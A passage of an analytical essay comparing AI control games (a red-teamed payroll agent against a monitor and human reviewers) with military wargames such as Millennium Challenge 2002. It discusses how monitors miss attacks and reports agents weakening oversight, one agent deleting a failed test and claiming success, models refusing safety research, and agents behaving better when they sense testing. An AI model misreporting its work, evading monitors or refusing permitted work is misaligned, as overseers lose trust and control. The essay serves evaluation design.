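**Task mix.** Suppose the 1,000 honest jobs in the game were all routine updates, and the payroll monitor sent 5% of them to the reviewer with its threshold set at a suspicion score of 6. The firm's real work also includes honest jobs that look suspicious because they rewrite approval rules. To keep sending only 5% of honest jobs to the reviewer, the firm has to raise the threshold to 8. If 60 of the 141 attacks the monitor caught scored 6 or 7, it now misses 69 of the 150 attacks instead of nine. Its miss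 rate rises from 6% to 46%, though neither the monitor nor the attacks have changed.

Jobs in the game should be as long as real ones. Suppose a monitor judges each action separately and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If its errors are independent, an honest job of ten actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a job of 100 has a 63% chance. A game built from short jobs would make the reviewer's workload look much lighter than it is. It could also miss harm that builds up over many jobs. Weuve and colleagues list a similar failure in wargames that end before anyone can see the results of the players' actions.

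The agent in the game needs every tool the real agent has that could help an attacker or a defender. If the real agent can send email and the agent in the game can't, the results will omit every attack that needs email, and no record will show the omission. An extra tool does less damage, because any attack that uses it is visible in the results, and someone can examine and dismiss it.

### Rare attacks and human reviewers

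A control game has to exaggerate how often attacks occur, because a red team that attacked once in 100,000 actions would produce almost nothing to score. The higher attack rate distorts some results but not others.

Take a monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest actions. If *p* is the share of actions that are attacks, the share of its alarms that are real is

*0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))*

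Over a million actions, this gives the following results.

| How common attacks are | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One action in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| One in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| One in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| One in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. When half of all actions are attacks, about 99% of its alarms are real, but when one action in 100,000 is an attack, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real in the last row, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.0009% of honest actions, or one in 111,000. Testers would need several hundred thousand honest actions to measure a rate that low.

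Nobody knows which row fits a real company, partly because the answer depends on what counts as an attack. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. None triggered the highest severity level, and about 1,000, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own red-teaming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset. The OpenAI figure counts alerts in one company's system, while the 1.9% covers a broad kind of misbehaviour that needn't involve any plan to cause harm. A hostile agent might also choose to attack rarely as part of its strategy.

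At five minutes per alarm, human reviewers in the last row's scenario would spend about 834 hours finding nine attacks. A reviewer who approved every flagged action without reading it would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In a game where half the actions are attacks, a reviewer could be right almost as often by rejecting every flagged action unread.

People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, miss it more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, despite their training.

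*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people remain about as able to tell them from other items, but demand more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large on average, though the average may be too high because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. The shift was larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right. It disappears in some tasks without this feedback, and reverses in some sorting tasks, where people start counting more things as targets.

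A control game should therefore also match the feedback that real reviewers get. A company usually can't tell its reviewers whether each action they approved was an attack, so a game that gives them this feedback could exaggerate how many attacks they would miss. These experiments also used images, so the percentages may not carry over to reading an agent's records. If they did, and a reviewer missed 30% of the attacks that reached them, the whole defence would stop 63% of attacks instead of 90%.

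Fatigue adds to the problem. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (2023) reports that a trained, motivated analyst's ability to spot threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes, and that large numbers of harmless signals worsen the decline. In the trilemma, Reddie and colleagues want engaged players because bored ones make careless decisions, but a real reviewer's job may be boring, and a lively two-hour exercise would not reproduce that boredom.

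If one alarm in 1,112 is real, as in the last row, a realistic test that showed reviewers 30 attacks would need more than 33,000 alarms. The firm can use far fewer by testing the monitor and the reviewers separately. It first measures the monitor's catch rate on a large set of attacks and its false alarm rate on a large set of honest work. Neither rate depends on the mix of the two if the monitor judges each action alone. The firm then gives reviewers long sessions in which attacks make up perhaps 1% or 2% of the alarms. That share is still higher than in real use, so the test may overstate how well reviewers perform, but by much less than a game in which nearly every alarm is real.

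Some testers may prefer to replace the reviewer with a fixed probability, such as a 70% chance of recognising each attack that the monitor flags. Rubel distrusts this use of dice. In one instructional game, a small Red force did heavy damage to a larger fleet through a run of lucky rolls, and a Blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Repeating the game many times would average out the luck, but the 70% would still be an assumption, and it would stay the same however many false alarms the reviewer had just read.

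### How rules tilt the result

Rules can make a game harder or easier for the defence than reality would be. The game is harder if the red team may read the monitor's instructions and a real attacker could not. Time limits and forbidden moves make it easier, because they remove attacks that a real agent could attempt. Rubel warns that Red players may also become cynical and stop trying if the controllers keep them from taking reasonable actions.

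A fixed end usually makes a control game milder too, since it cuts off slow attacks, but it can also make the game harsher. Rubel observes that players take more risks when there is no "tomorrow" to plan for after the last move, and Blue players in Cold War games often lost amphibious groups they had left exposed. A red team that only has to get through the current check can try things that a real saboteur would avoid for fear of being discovered later.

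When a game has both kinds of rule, we can know which way each rule shifts the result without knowing which way they shift it together. In this invented example, one red team attacks the same defence under four sets of rules.

| | One day to prepare | One month to prepare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot read the monitor's instructions | 2% | 6% |
| Can read the monitor's instructions | 3% | 20% |

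The firm thinks a real attacker would have plenty of time but would not see the instructions, so the realistic figure is 6%. It can run only a one-day game, and it lets the red team read the instructions as a precaution. The result is 3%, half the realistic figure, yet the firm describes it as conservative. Reading the instructions adds 14 points when the red team has a month but only one point when it has a day, so testing each rule separately could also mislead the firm.

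Time limits are a concern because the red team that Griffin and colleagues worked with had little success for several weeks. A firm that can't run the game for a month could compare the red team's success rate after one day, three days and a week. If the rate is still climbing at the end of the week, a week is probably too short to show how well the red team can do.

Supporters of harsh rules reply that nobody needs an exact figure, because a defence has a margin of safety if the red team fails despite knowing more than any real attacker would. This is a good argument when every departure from reality favours the red team, since the true success rates of the attacks it tried then can't exceed their rates in the game. But the red team may still have missed stronger attacks. The margin also doesn't help much with ranking defences, because reading a monitor's instructions might help the red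 team far more against one monitor than against another.

The argument also fails if one of the rules is mild, unless the firm can show that the harsh rules outweigh it. The payroll game has one harsh rule and one mild rule. The harsh rule counts the six attacks that broke the payroll software, which a real firm would soon notice. Without it, the number that got through could fall from nine to as few as three. The mild rule is to assume that the reviewer catches every flagged attack. If the reviewer missed 30% of the 141 flagged attacks, about 42 more would get through, and the attack success rate would rise from 4.5% to about 25%.

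## Incentives of the red team, the blue team and the sponsor

The payroll firm could get every rule right and still learn nothing if its red team wasn't really trying. According to Rubel, wargaming rests on a fundamental, usually unspoken assumption that players make the best decisions they can. They may decide wrongly, since somebody has to lose, but not carelessly or perversely. He thinks a breach of this assumption is easier to understand than other artifacts but harder to detect.

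Players at the ControlConf party stopped trying because they were bored, and Rubel lists alienation and malice as other causes. Ignorance does similar damage. Rubel would reject the results of a game meant to test a doctrine if the key players didn't know the doctrine. Players also "fight the scenario", objecting to the story or the forces on each side as a hedge against losing. Red players have a better reason than most to stop trying if they believe the controllers have rigged the game, as happened in a $250 million game in 2002.

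### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. The command developed ways for the American armed services to fight together. Its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise as the country's largest joint experiment ever, with over 13,500 service members at 25 locations. The experiment's main purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that a well-informed force could combine military, diplomatic and economic pressure to end a conflict quickly.

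*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the exercise from the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials. Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, and played an unnamed country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran, in a scenario set in 2007. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, chose Van Riper for being a "devious sort of guy" and announced beforehand that Red had "the ability to win here".

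Van Riper had reason to want that promise. In the command's 2001 game, the controllers told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue's commander never knew where they were, but the controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its concepts. According to War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, independent analysts had recommended scrapping three of those concepts after smaller tests, and the command responded by replacing them with its own analysts.

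Blue opened the 2002 game with an eight-point ultimatum whose final demand was surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Nineteen ships sank, including the carrier and five amphibious ships. Van Riper estimated that the attack took five to ten minutes.

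Blue had had some warning. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), quotes a Blue intelligence summary from two weeks earlier that described Red practising near-simultaneous missile strikes on a major ship. The day before Blue's deadline ran out, Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

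The sinking threatened the rest of the schedule. Real troops were waiting in North Carolina and California to practise a forced entry, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Kernan told Zenko that he "didn't have a lot of choice", and he had the controllers refloat the ships. They officially ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the controllers reached this ruling by starting from the smallest fleet that would let Blue carry on.

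On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Messages reproduced in Van Riper's report ordered Red's air-defence units to turn on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If that didn't clear a path, the controllers would switch off the remaining units. Under new rules for the night shift, Red would not start a fight on land "but Blue may". Zenko recounts that the controllers also forbade Red to shoot at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops.

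Red asked more than once to use its chemical weapons and was refused, for different reasons. On 29 July the exercise director said that using them didn't fit the character Van Riper was playing. On 1 August Red was told that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. Kernan later told reporters that contaminated ground would have delayed the live troops for longer than their aircraft were available. All three reasons may be true, but only the first concerns how an enemy would behave.

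When Van Riper complained, Kernan told him, "You are playing out of character." Six days into the game, Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. The controllers continued to script events. Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also couldn't find the general whom Van Riper had been playing, so from 5 August the controllers scripted the general's location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

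### How the sponsor described the result

According to Zenko, officials told the press that the game had validated every major concept. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, reported in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that most participants judged the game a success and that several of its insights warranted "immediate investment". The command opened its final report by calling the game its "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far. But in the same 752-page report, which became public only in 2010, the command also admitted that Red's free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" (quoted in Zenko). The Pentagon did not release any of Van Riper's report until 2024, when it released part of it, eleven years after a researcher asked for it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech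 Warfare* (2024).

Kernan was more careful than some of his colleagues. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a Pentagon briefing that September, he said only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, but said he wished he hadn't used the words "free play".

He also argued that the sinking was partly an artifact of how the exercise was run. The live ships taking part had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to the same positions. Red could therefore plainly see ships that would normally have fought from over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defences because those defences kept attacking commercial traffic.

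Van Riper's report contains a partial check on this argument. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had estimated Blue's losses from the simulation. The staff then discovered that the software had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer removed every hit by those missiles, and Blue's losses fell by one ship. His correction accounts for one fault in the software, but not for the position of the fleet. Settling that required replaying the strike with the ships over the horizon. Kernan himself said an advantage of simulation is that you can stop, "re-cock" and do it again.

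Refloating the ships was reasonable, since the live troops still needed an exercise, and Bell's team used what it had learned to fend off later attacks. The mistake was to treat Blue's later, scripted victory as evidence for the concepts. A control team could face the same choice if the red team broke the whole defence on the first day of a month-long game. It would make sense to block that attack and play on, but the report should give the first day's result separately and say that all later results assume somebody has fixed the flaw.

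Some findings from Millennium Challenge don't depend on Red. Kernan reported that Blue's commander, working from a transport aircraft, stayed in touch with over 400 planners and commanders except for about 15 minutes. The aircraft and the communications were real, so this is a measurement of the kind Rubel accepts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002) relayed an air force general's report that stealth aircraft had major success against long-range air-defence missiles. The controllers had told Red's air defences to turn on their radars and take the strikes, so that result is weak evidence about an enemy that keeps its radars off. Van Riper thought nobody should conclude anything from Blue's missile defence either, because by his count Blue fired 67 more interceptors than it would have owned even if the first deliveries had arrived a year early.

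Van Riper wasn't a neutral witness. Zenko points out that most accounts of the game rely on him, and that he distrusted the concepts from the start and set out to expose them. Such distrust can help a red player, because it gives him a reason to look hard for flaws, but it also makes him a less reliable judge of whether the game was fair. The command's own admission of scripting is therefore better evidence than his complaint.

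### The games before Midway

The usual example of a rigged wargame is the one the Japanese navy held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) gives the familiar version, in which several Japanese carriers sank in the game and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle.

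Rubel defends the umpires. In his account they revived one carrier, which American bombers had hit from level flight on a very unlikely roll of the dice. Level bombers had generally done badly against ships, so he thinks the umpires were right to overrule the dice. He does fault the planners, who seem to have ignored a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid on Midway. Their plan relied on surprise and they had no time to write another, but Rubel thinks they should at least have searched that part of the ocean more thoroughly. His source is a 1955 book by Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval officer, so the details depend on one man's account.

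A fair reason for reversing a result applies no matter which side benefits. For example, level bombers rarely hit ships, and this is true for both sides. Reversing a result because Blue needed more ships to continue the exercise is unfair, since that reason could only help Blue.

In a control game, people may be tempted to discard a successful attack because a real agent "would never do that", without applying the same standard to failed attacks. Suppose the payroll firm discards three of its nine successful attacks as unrealistic. The attack success rate falls from 4.5% to 3.0%. But if the firm applied the same standard to the 191 failed attempts, it might have to discard a third of those too, leaving six successes in 133 attempts, which is 4.5% again. The firm can avoid this bias by having someone judge each attempt's realism before learning whether it worked.

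Rubel calls unwelcome findings like the ambush "whispers", because they are easy to dismiss. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly showed that a fleet sent to relieve the Philippines would need island bases on the way. The US Navy still took many years to abandon the idea of sailing there directly from Hawaii.

### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

The people in charge of a game can spoil it without anyone cheating. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) blames the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. They usually know little about designing games, even if they once knew more, and he considers it a conflict of interest for them to influence the design.

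Downes-Martin had watched this happen. In one major wargame, a leader above the game director joined with the sponsor's representative to force a change of design halfway through, over the director's objections. The analysts lost information the sponsor needed and could no longer relate results from before the change to results from after it. In another, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play, which seriously damaged the results for its four-star sponsor. On a third occasion, a sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin the sponsor's top priority. He insisted on hearing it from the sponsor in person, and the sponsor flatly contradicted them.

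Downes-Martin also cites research on scientific fraud, which found three risk factors in nearly every case: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. He thinks all three may apply to the people behind any important wargame. His evidence comes from his own long career, so it shows how interference happens but not how often.

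His main remedy is an interview with the sponsor before anyone designs the game. The director asks four questions in order: what do you want, why do you want it, why don't you have it, and when do you leave this job? At the payroll firm, the head of security might answer that she wants a control game because the board has to approve the agent in March. She might say she doesn't have one because her predecessor ran a test that went badly and shelved the results, and that she moves to another post in February. The director would then know that the sponsor needs a pass, that an earlier failure exists, and that she will be gone before anyone acts on the result.

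If a superior still insists on changing the game during play, Downes-Martin advises the director to explain the likely harm, obey a direct order, and record in the final report who asked for the change and what it did. Readers can then see the interference, but only if the director is willing to report it. Downes-Martin therefore wants directors to have no career stake in the outcome and to work for organisations whose funding the sponsor doesn't control. Rubel has the same worry about contractors, who have a reason to tell sponsors what they want to hear because they generally hope for more work.

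### Making the sponsor play Red

In October 2017, seventeen experienced wargamers met to work out what makes a game valid. Half the group listed the features of honest games, while the other half asked how they would build a game to deceive the person relying on it (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*).

The second list is more useful for checking a control game. A dishonest designer could let the sponsor lead Blue, put advocates of the new idea among the adjudicators, and exclude a whole type of attack by narrowing the game's scope. The designer could also fill the teams with people who don't know the systems, and keep the play dull so that nobody notices the trick. Most of these features could also result from accident or a tight budget, so finding one doesn't prove bad faith.

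The group proposed 29 countermeasures, including an independent board to review the design and outside monitors to watch the play. Two are simple enough for any control team to adopt: Blue must be able to lose, and the sponsor and anyone else with a stake in the result should play Red, never Blue or adjudicator.

The firm can check whether a Blue loss would matter by writing down, before play starts, which results would make it change the defence or delay the agent. If it can't name any, a Blue loss would not affect either decision.

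A sponsor who plays on the red team can't protect the defence as a blue player or referee, and she sees its weaknesses for herself. But being on the red team doesn't make her want to find them. A head of security who needs the defence to pass by March could help the blue team by attacking badly. She may not be good at attacking anyway, so the rest of the red team should be able to win without her.

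The group's definition of validity has a similar weakness, because one of its conditions is that the sponsor accepts the game as valid. A sponsor's approval makes it more likely that someone will use the result, but it isn't evidence that the result is correct. One member wrote that a game should count as valid if the sponsor leaves satisfied and with the objectives met. By that standard, Joint Forces Command could have called Millennium Challenge valid. The group did say that its conditions were necessary but not sufficient, and it also required honest reporting and play that follows the design.

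### One contractor on both sides

American nuclear power plants test their guards with mock attacks, in which a team with simulated weapons tries to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised these exercises. Plants had made Blue stronger than usual by adding guards or barriers for the test, and Red was weaker than real attackers would be because its members had no training in terrorist tactics and carried unrealistic weapons.

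The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then planned to use a trained attack force. In 2004, the GAO testified to Congress that the nuclear industry had chosen Wackenhut to supply this force, and that Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half the plants due for testing. The GAO said this raised questions about the force's independence. The commission later required the attackers to be separate from the guards, and barred attackers from exercises at their own plants.

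That rule keeps a guard from attacking his colleagues, but the company still profits when its guards do well, and it could also gain if a rival's guards do badly. This conflict of interest might make tests of its own guards too easy and tests of its rivals' guards too hard. Comparing two plants' results would then be less reliable than either result alone. The same could happen if an AI security company sold monitors and also red-teamed its competitors' monitors.

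### What a red team is paid to find

Even an independent red team responds to how the firm pays it. Suppose it has found an attack that succeeds 5% of the time. In its remaining time, it can either run this attack 200 more times or develop a new idea and run that 200 times. The new idea has a one in ten chance of working at all, but if it does, it will succeed 30% of the time.

| How the firm pays | Repeat the known attack | Develop the new idea |
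| --- | --- | --- |
| For each successful attempt | 10 successes expected | 6 successes expected |
| For the highest success rate found | 5% | 7.5% on average |

Suppose a firm hires a red team that has an attack with a 5% success rate and an untested idea for a better one. If the firm pays for each success, the team should stick with the attack it has. If the firm pays for the highest success rate, the team should try the new idea, because it can still report 5% if the idea fails. Paying for the highest rate suits a firm that wants to know its worst case. A flat fee rewards neither choice, and the team may stop when the contract allows.

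Deadlines have a similar effect. If a red team has a 10% chance each week of finding a serious flaw, it has a 34% chance of finding one in four weeks and a 72% chance in twelve. Real searches are less regular. A firm that had hired Griffin and colleagues' red team for only the first few weeks of the search would have thought its monitor was excellent.

The blue team can win by flagging every job if the firm rewards it only for catching attacks, which is why the payroll game limits how many honest jobs may go to the reviewer. Blue may also make a special effort for the test, as the nuclear plants did when they added guards. A reviewer who knows the game runs on Tuesday will read more carefully that day. The firm can reduce this effect by mixing staged attacks into ordinary work without announcing the dates, as long as the reviewers have agreed to this in general.

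### When a model plays Red

Using an AI model as the red team avoids the problems of boredom and wanting another contract, but the model may refuse to attack. Souly and colleagues found that two Claude models in their mock AI lab often refused to help with safety research, objecting to its direction or scope, among other things. A model that refuses ordinary safety work may also refuse to play a saboteur, even in a game meant to improve safety.

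The firm can count open refusals. In the payroll game, the agent failed to remove the approval rule in 50 of its 200 attempts. If 40 of those were refusals, the agent attacked only 160 times, and its success rate was 5.6% rather than 4.5%. Half-hearted attacks are a bigger problem because the record doesn't show which attacks were half-hearted. If an agent removes the rule but makes little effort to hide it, the monitor gets credit for a catch that came from the attacker's carelessness.

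The firm could first give the agent the same harmful task in a test system with no monitor and no need for secrecy. If the agent fails there too, it may be unable or unwilling to do the task, and its failures in the game are not evidence that the defence works. The firm could also plant an easy flaw, similar to Kaur's positive control, and see whether the agent uses it. Failure to use the flaw would be a clear warning, but success would be less informative, since a model might exploit an obvious flaw and still hold back on a difficult one. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, because they are less likely to all hold back on the same tasks.

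Published arguments for control defences usually assume that the red team attacks at least as well as the AI it represents. This is hard to show, because a red team that is holding back can produce the same record of failures as one that is trying its hardest. A red team built around this year's model may also be a poor substitute for next year's, so the firm would have to repeat the game for each new agent even if the defence hadn't changed.

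### Developers that test their own defences

AI companies often sponsor the tests of their own safeguards, and the risk factors Downes-Martin describes fit this situation fairly well. A company that has built a defence expects it to work, and its staff may have a release date to meet. Control games should do better than wargames on the last factor, since anyone with the same model, tasks and monitor could rerun the game. In practice, only the company may have all three, and outsiders then have to trust its account.

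An outside reviewer with access to internal evidence can make up for some of this. In November 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report and said the company had understated how much its AI progress was accelerating. The review was about the pace of research, not a control game, but it shows that an outsider can publicly contradict a developer's account of its own risks. That month METR also published an assessment of the acceleration, based partly on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason may be sound, but readers can't check it, so they have to rely on METR's judgement instead of the company's.

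## Whether behaviour in the game stands for behaviour outside it

Even if everyone in the payroll game does their best and follows the rules, the agent attacks only because the red team told it to. From the agent's 200 attempts, the firm can learn something about what a hostile agent could get away with, but almost nothing about what an agent would do without that instruction.

### Could and would

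Wargamers have a similar difficulty when Americans play a foreign enemy. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, writes that few people are both experts in how another country thinks and able to get a security clearance. Expatriates often have political agendas and may not know how their own governments make decisions. Red therefore tends to reason like Blue, which wargamers call mirror imaging. This spoils a game about Red's intentions. Downes-Martin thinks it does no harm in a game about how Blue copes with Red's capabilities, because Red then only has to be as dangerous as those capabilities permit, even if the real enemy would behave differently.

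Control games mostly measure capabilities. If an agent does *N* jobs a year, attacks in a share *w* of them, and succeeds in a share *c* of its attacks, the firm should expect *N × w × c* successful attacks a year. The payroll game estimates *c*, at least for one kind of attack. It can't estimate *w*, because the red team's instruction set *w* to 1. With 100,000 jobs a year and *c* at 4.5%, the game's results fit equally well with an agent that attacks once in a million jobs and succeeds about once in 220 years, and with one that attacks once in a hundred jobs and succeeds 45 times a year.

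The game shows how the agent responds to a harmful request, but this only measures obedience. An agent might remove the approval rule when asked but never do so unasked, or refuse the request and still attack for reasons of its own.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its account of Deployment Simulation, a method it uses while developing models. It says tests before release have had two intertwined goals. Testers want to see how a model handles very rare situations, and to learn which bad behaviours will appear in use and how often. One set of prompts is unlikely to serve both goals, since prompts chosen for their difficulty will give a wrong estimate of how often bad behaviours appear in use.

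The two questions overlap in one place, because an attacker's habits affect its chance of success. Suppose attacks succeed 36% of the time on one payroll job in ten, and 1% of the time on the rest. A red team that attacks jobs at random will report a 4.5% success rate. An agent that can recognise the easy jobs and waits for one will succeed 36% of the time. A control team can find out what a patient attacker could do by letting the red team choose when to attack, but it still won't know whether a real attacker would be patient.

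Evidence about what agents would do has to come from agents that nobody has told to misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied such agents in 8,600 real coding sessions and found that they seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. This is a real tendency, but it is a common and fairly petty kind of misconduct, and we can infer little from it about how often an agent would attempt deliberate sabotage.

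### Players who know nobody will get hurt

The problem also arises with human players. Rubel observes that they tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. He gives three reasons. The game has no "tomorrow" after the last move, nobody can die, and a player commanding a whole operation may have no subordinates to protest loudly when he puts them in needless danger. Rubel bases this on his experience as a gamer and doesn't quantify the tendency, but he thinks designers should structure their games to limit it.

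An overly aggressive red team is a minor problem for a firm that wants to know what an attacker could do, but unrealistic behaviour by the blue team is more serious. Stopping a payroll job in a game doesn't delay anyone's wages or lead the payroll manager to complain. At work it would do both, and a reviewer might start letting doubtful jobs through. The game would then understate how many flagged attacks get past her. The firm could reduce this error by penalising reviewers in the game for wrongly stopping jobs.

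Players may also know less than they think. Downes-Martin cites psychological research in which the least competent quarter of people tended to rank themselves in the second-highest quarter. In one wargame, several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more ideas that were supposed to be new. A sponsor who wants to see how experts would use a new idea may therefore see novices struggle with it instead. Downes-Martin suggests testing players on the material beforehand and running the game repeatedly with the same people.

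Someone who has read agents' records for a year may be much better at reviewing them than a beginner, or may have become much more casual about it. A firm can't find out which from a control game that uses beginners as reviewers for an afternoon.

### Can players predict their own decisions?

Downes-Martin argues, more radically, that people cannot predict how they would act under different information, so their decisions in a game are an unreliable guide to their decisions outside it. He repeats the claim in a conference paper, *Adjudication* (2011). If he is right, recruiting better players won't help, because even the person who will hold the real job can't show in a game what she will do in that job.

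His support for this is thin. He credits it to "research" but quotes only one sentence, from a 2006 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis about the American intelligence failure over Iraq. Jervis writes that even an introspective person with good reason to try cannot estimate how he or she would have behaved with different information. A historical study of intelligence failure can illustrate a claim about self-knowledge, but it doesn't test whether wargame players act as they would in a war.

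The quoted sentence also concerns a different activity, in which people estimate what they would have done. A player in a game makes a decision, usually against an opponent, and this might reveal things that introspection doesn't. Schelling defended games for much the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that players' decisions in a game carry some information about decisions outside it. Green, in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, reports that students who acted out the parties to a conflict had forecast the real decisions more accurately than game theorists had. People had expected the reverse, so Green collected forecasts for three more conflicts, of types that game theory experts preferred, in case the original selection had put them at a disadvantage. Role-play could still be inaccurate, since this shows only that it did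 better than game theorists.

Downes-Martin's remedy is also hard to reconcile with his premise. He wants analysts to study why players made and rejected decisions, and how they interpreted what they saw. Yet he starts the same quotation by saying that people are unaware of the reasons that move them, which would make players' explanations doubtful too. He partly concedes this in a diagram in the 2011 paper, where he notes that people's statements about their beliefs are unreliable.

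Downes-Martin's better idea is to compare the message a player intends a move to send with the message the opponent receives, as analysts did in a nuclear wargame at the Naval War College in 2009. He expects players' beliefs about what a move means to carry over to real life because beliefs resist contrary evidence, but he calls this a hypothesis. In the version of his argument published in the *Naval War College Review* in 2013, he blames designers for making players' decisions the main output of a game.

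A decision in a game needs some outside evidence before anyone treats it as a forecast. This is especially true of AI agents, because asking an agent whether it would ever sabotage its employer relies on the agent to predict its own behaviour, and a hostile agent would also have a reason to lie.

### A language model plays Russia

If people make poor substitutes for foreign leaders, a language model might do better. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of this by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. In November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played the alliance in a simulated Arctic crisis. ChatGPT 4.0, which was already an old model, played Russia.

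The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. In each of the game's five turns, the NATO players had half an hour to choose a response by majority, and the model produced a single Russian decision. The model's prompt gave weights to the main Russian institutions and included a penalty for escalation, which combined the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

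The model was a difficult opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic crude exports and released staged footage of the boarding. Some NATO players wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised the slow, deniable pressure as a tactic Russia uses.

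The experts were less convinced by the model's temperament. It was logical and measured, qualities that one expert said people don't always associate with the Kremlin. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took a wildly disproportionate step. It also got facts wrong. For example, it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

Wolfe traces the caution to two likely sources. Models trained on a great deal of written theory tend to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers, and the prompt penalised escalation. Because of that penalty, the finding that Russia kept its pressure below the level of open conflict in the game is partly circular.

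Wolfe suggests that future prompts should include a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation. The experts would probably find the simulated Russia more convincing, but the prompt would then contain their own theory of Vladimir Putin, so their approval would mostly show that the model had followed it. Nobody in this exercise compared the model with a human Red team or with real Russian decisions, and Wolfe accepts that checking the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult.

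*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares language models with 214 national security experts. The two groups separately played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. They broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the differences depended on which model was playing and how the researchers set it up. When the models wrote out a team's discussion before deciding, the imaginary players got along implausibly well. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions.

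That last result matters for control games, which often prompt an ordinary model to act as a saboteur. The models tested were several generations behind today's, and current ones may take on a role more fully. Still, a red team shouldn't assume that a model told "you are a hostile agent" will behave anything like a real one, because it is working from its own idea of a hostile agent and whatever details the prompt's writer thought to include.

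The saboteur in the payroll firm's game is today's model playing a hostile version of itself, and the firm hopes the result will still hold for the model it installs next year. When estimating what an attacker could do, the firm can partly allow for these differences by giving the red team extra help, such as more time or more knowledge of the defence. It has no similar way to allow for what next year's model would do, because making an attacker stronger doesn't make its motives more realistic, just as giving Red better missiles in a war game doesn't make the American officer playing Red think like a Russian one.

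### OpenAI compares tests with real use

Agents that are not told to attack pose a different problem, because they may recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The fear is that agents behave better when they think someone is checking.

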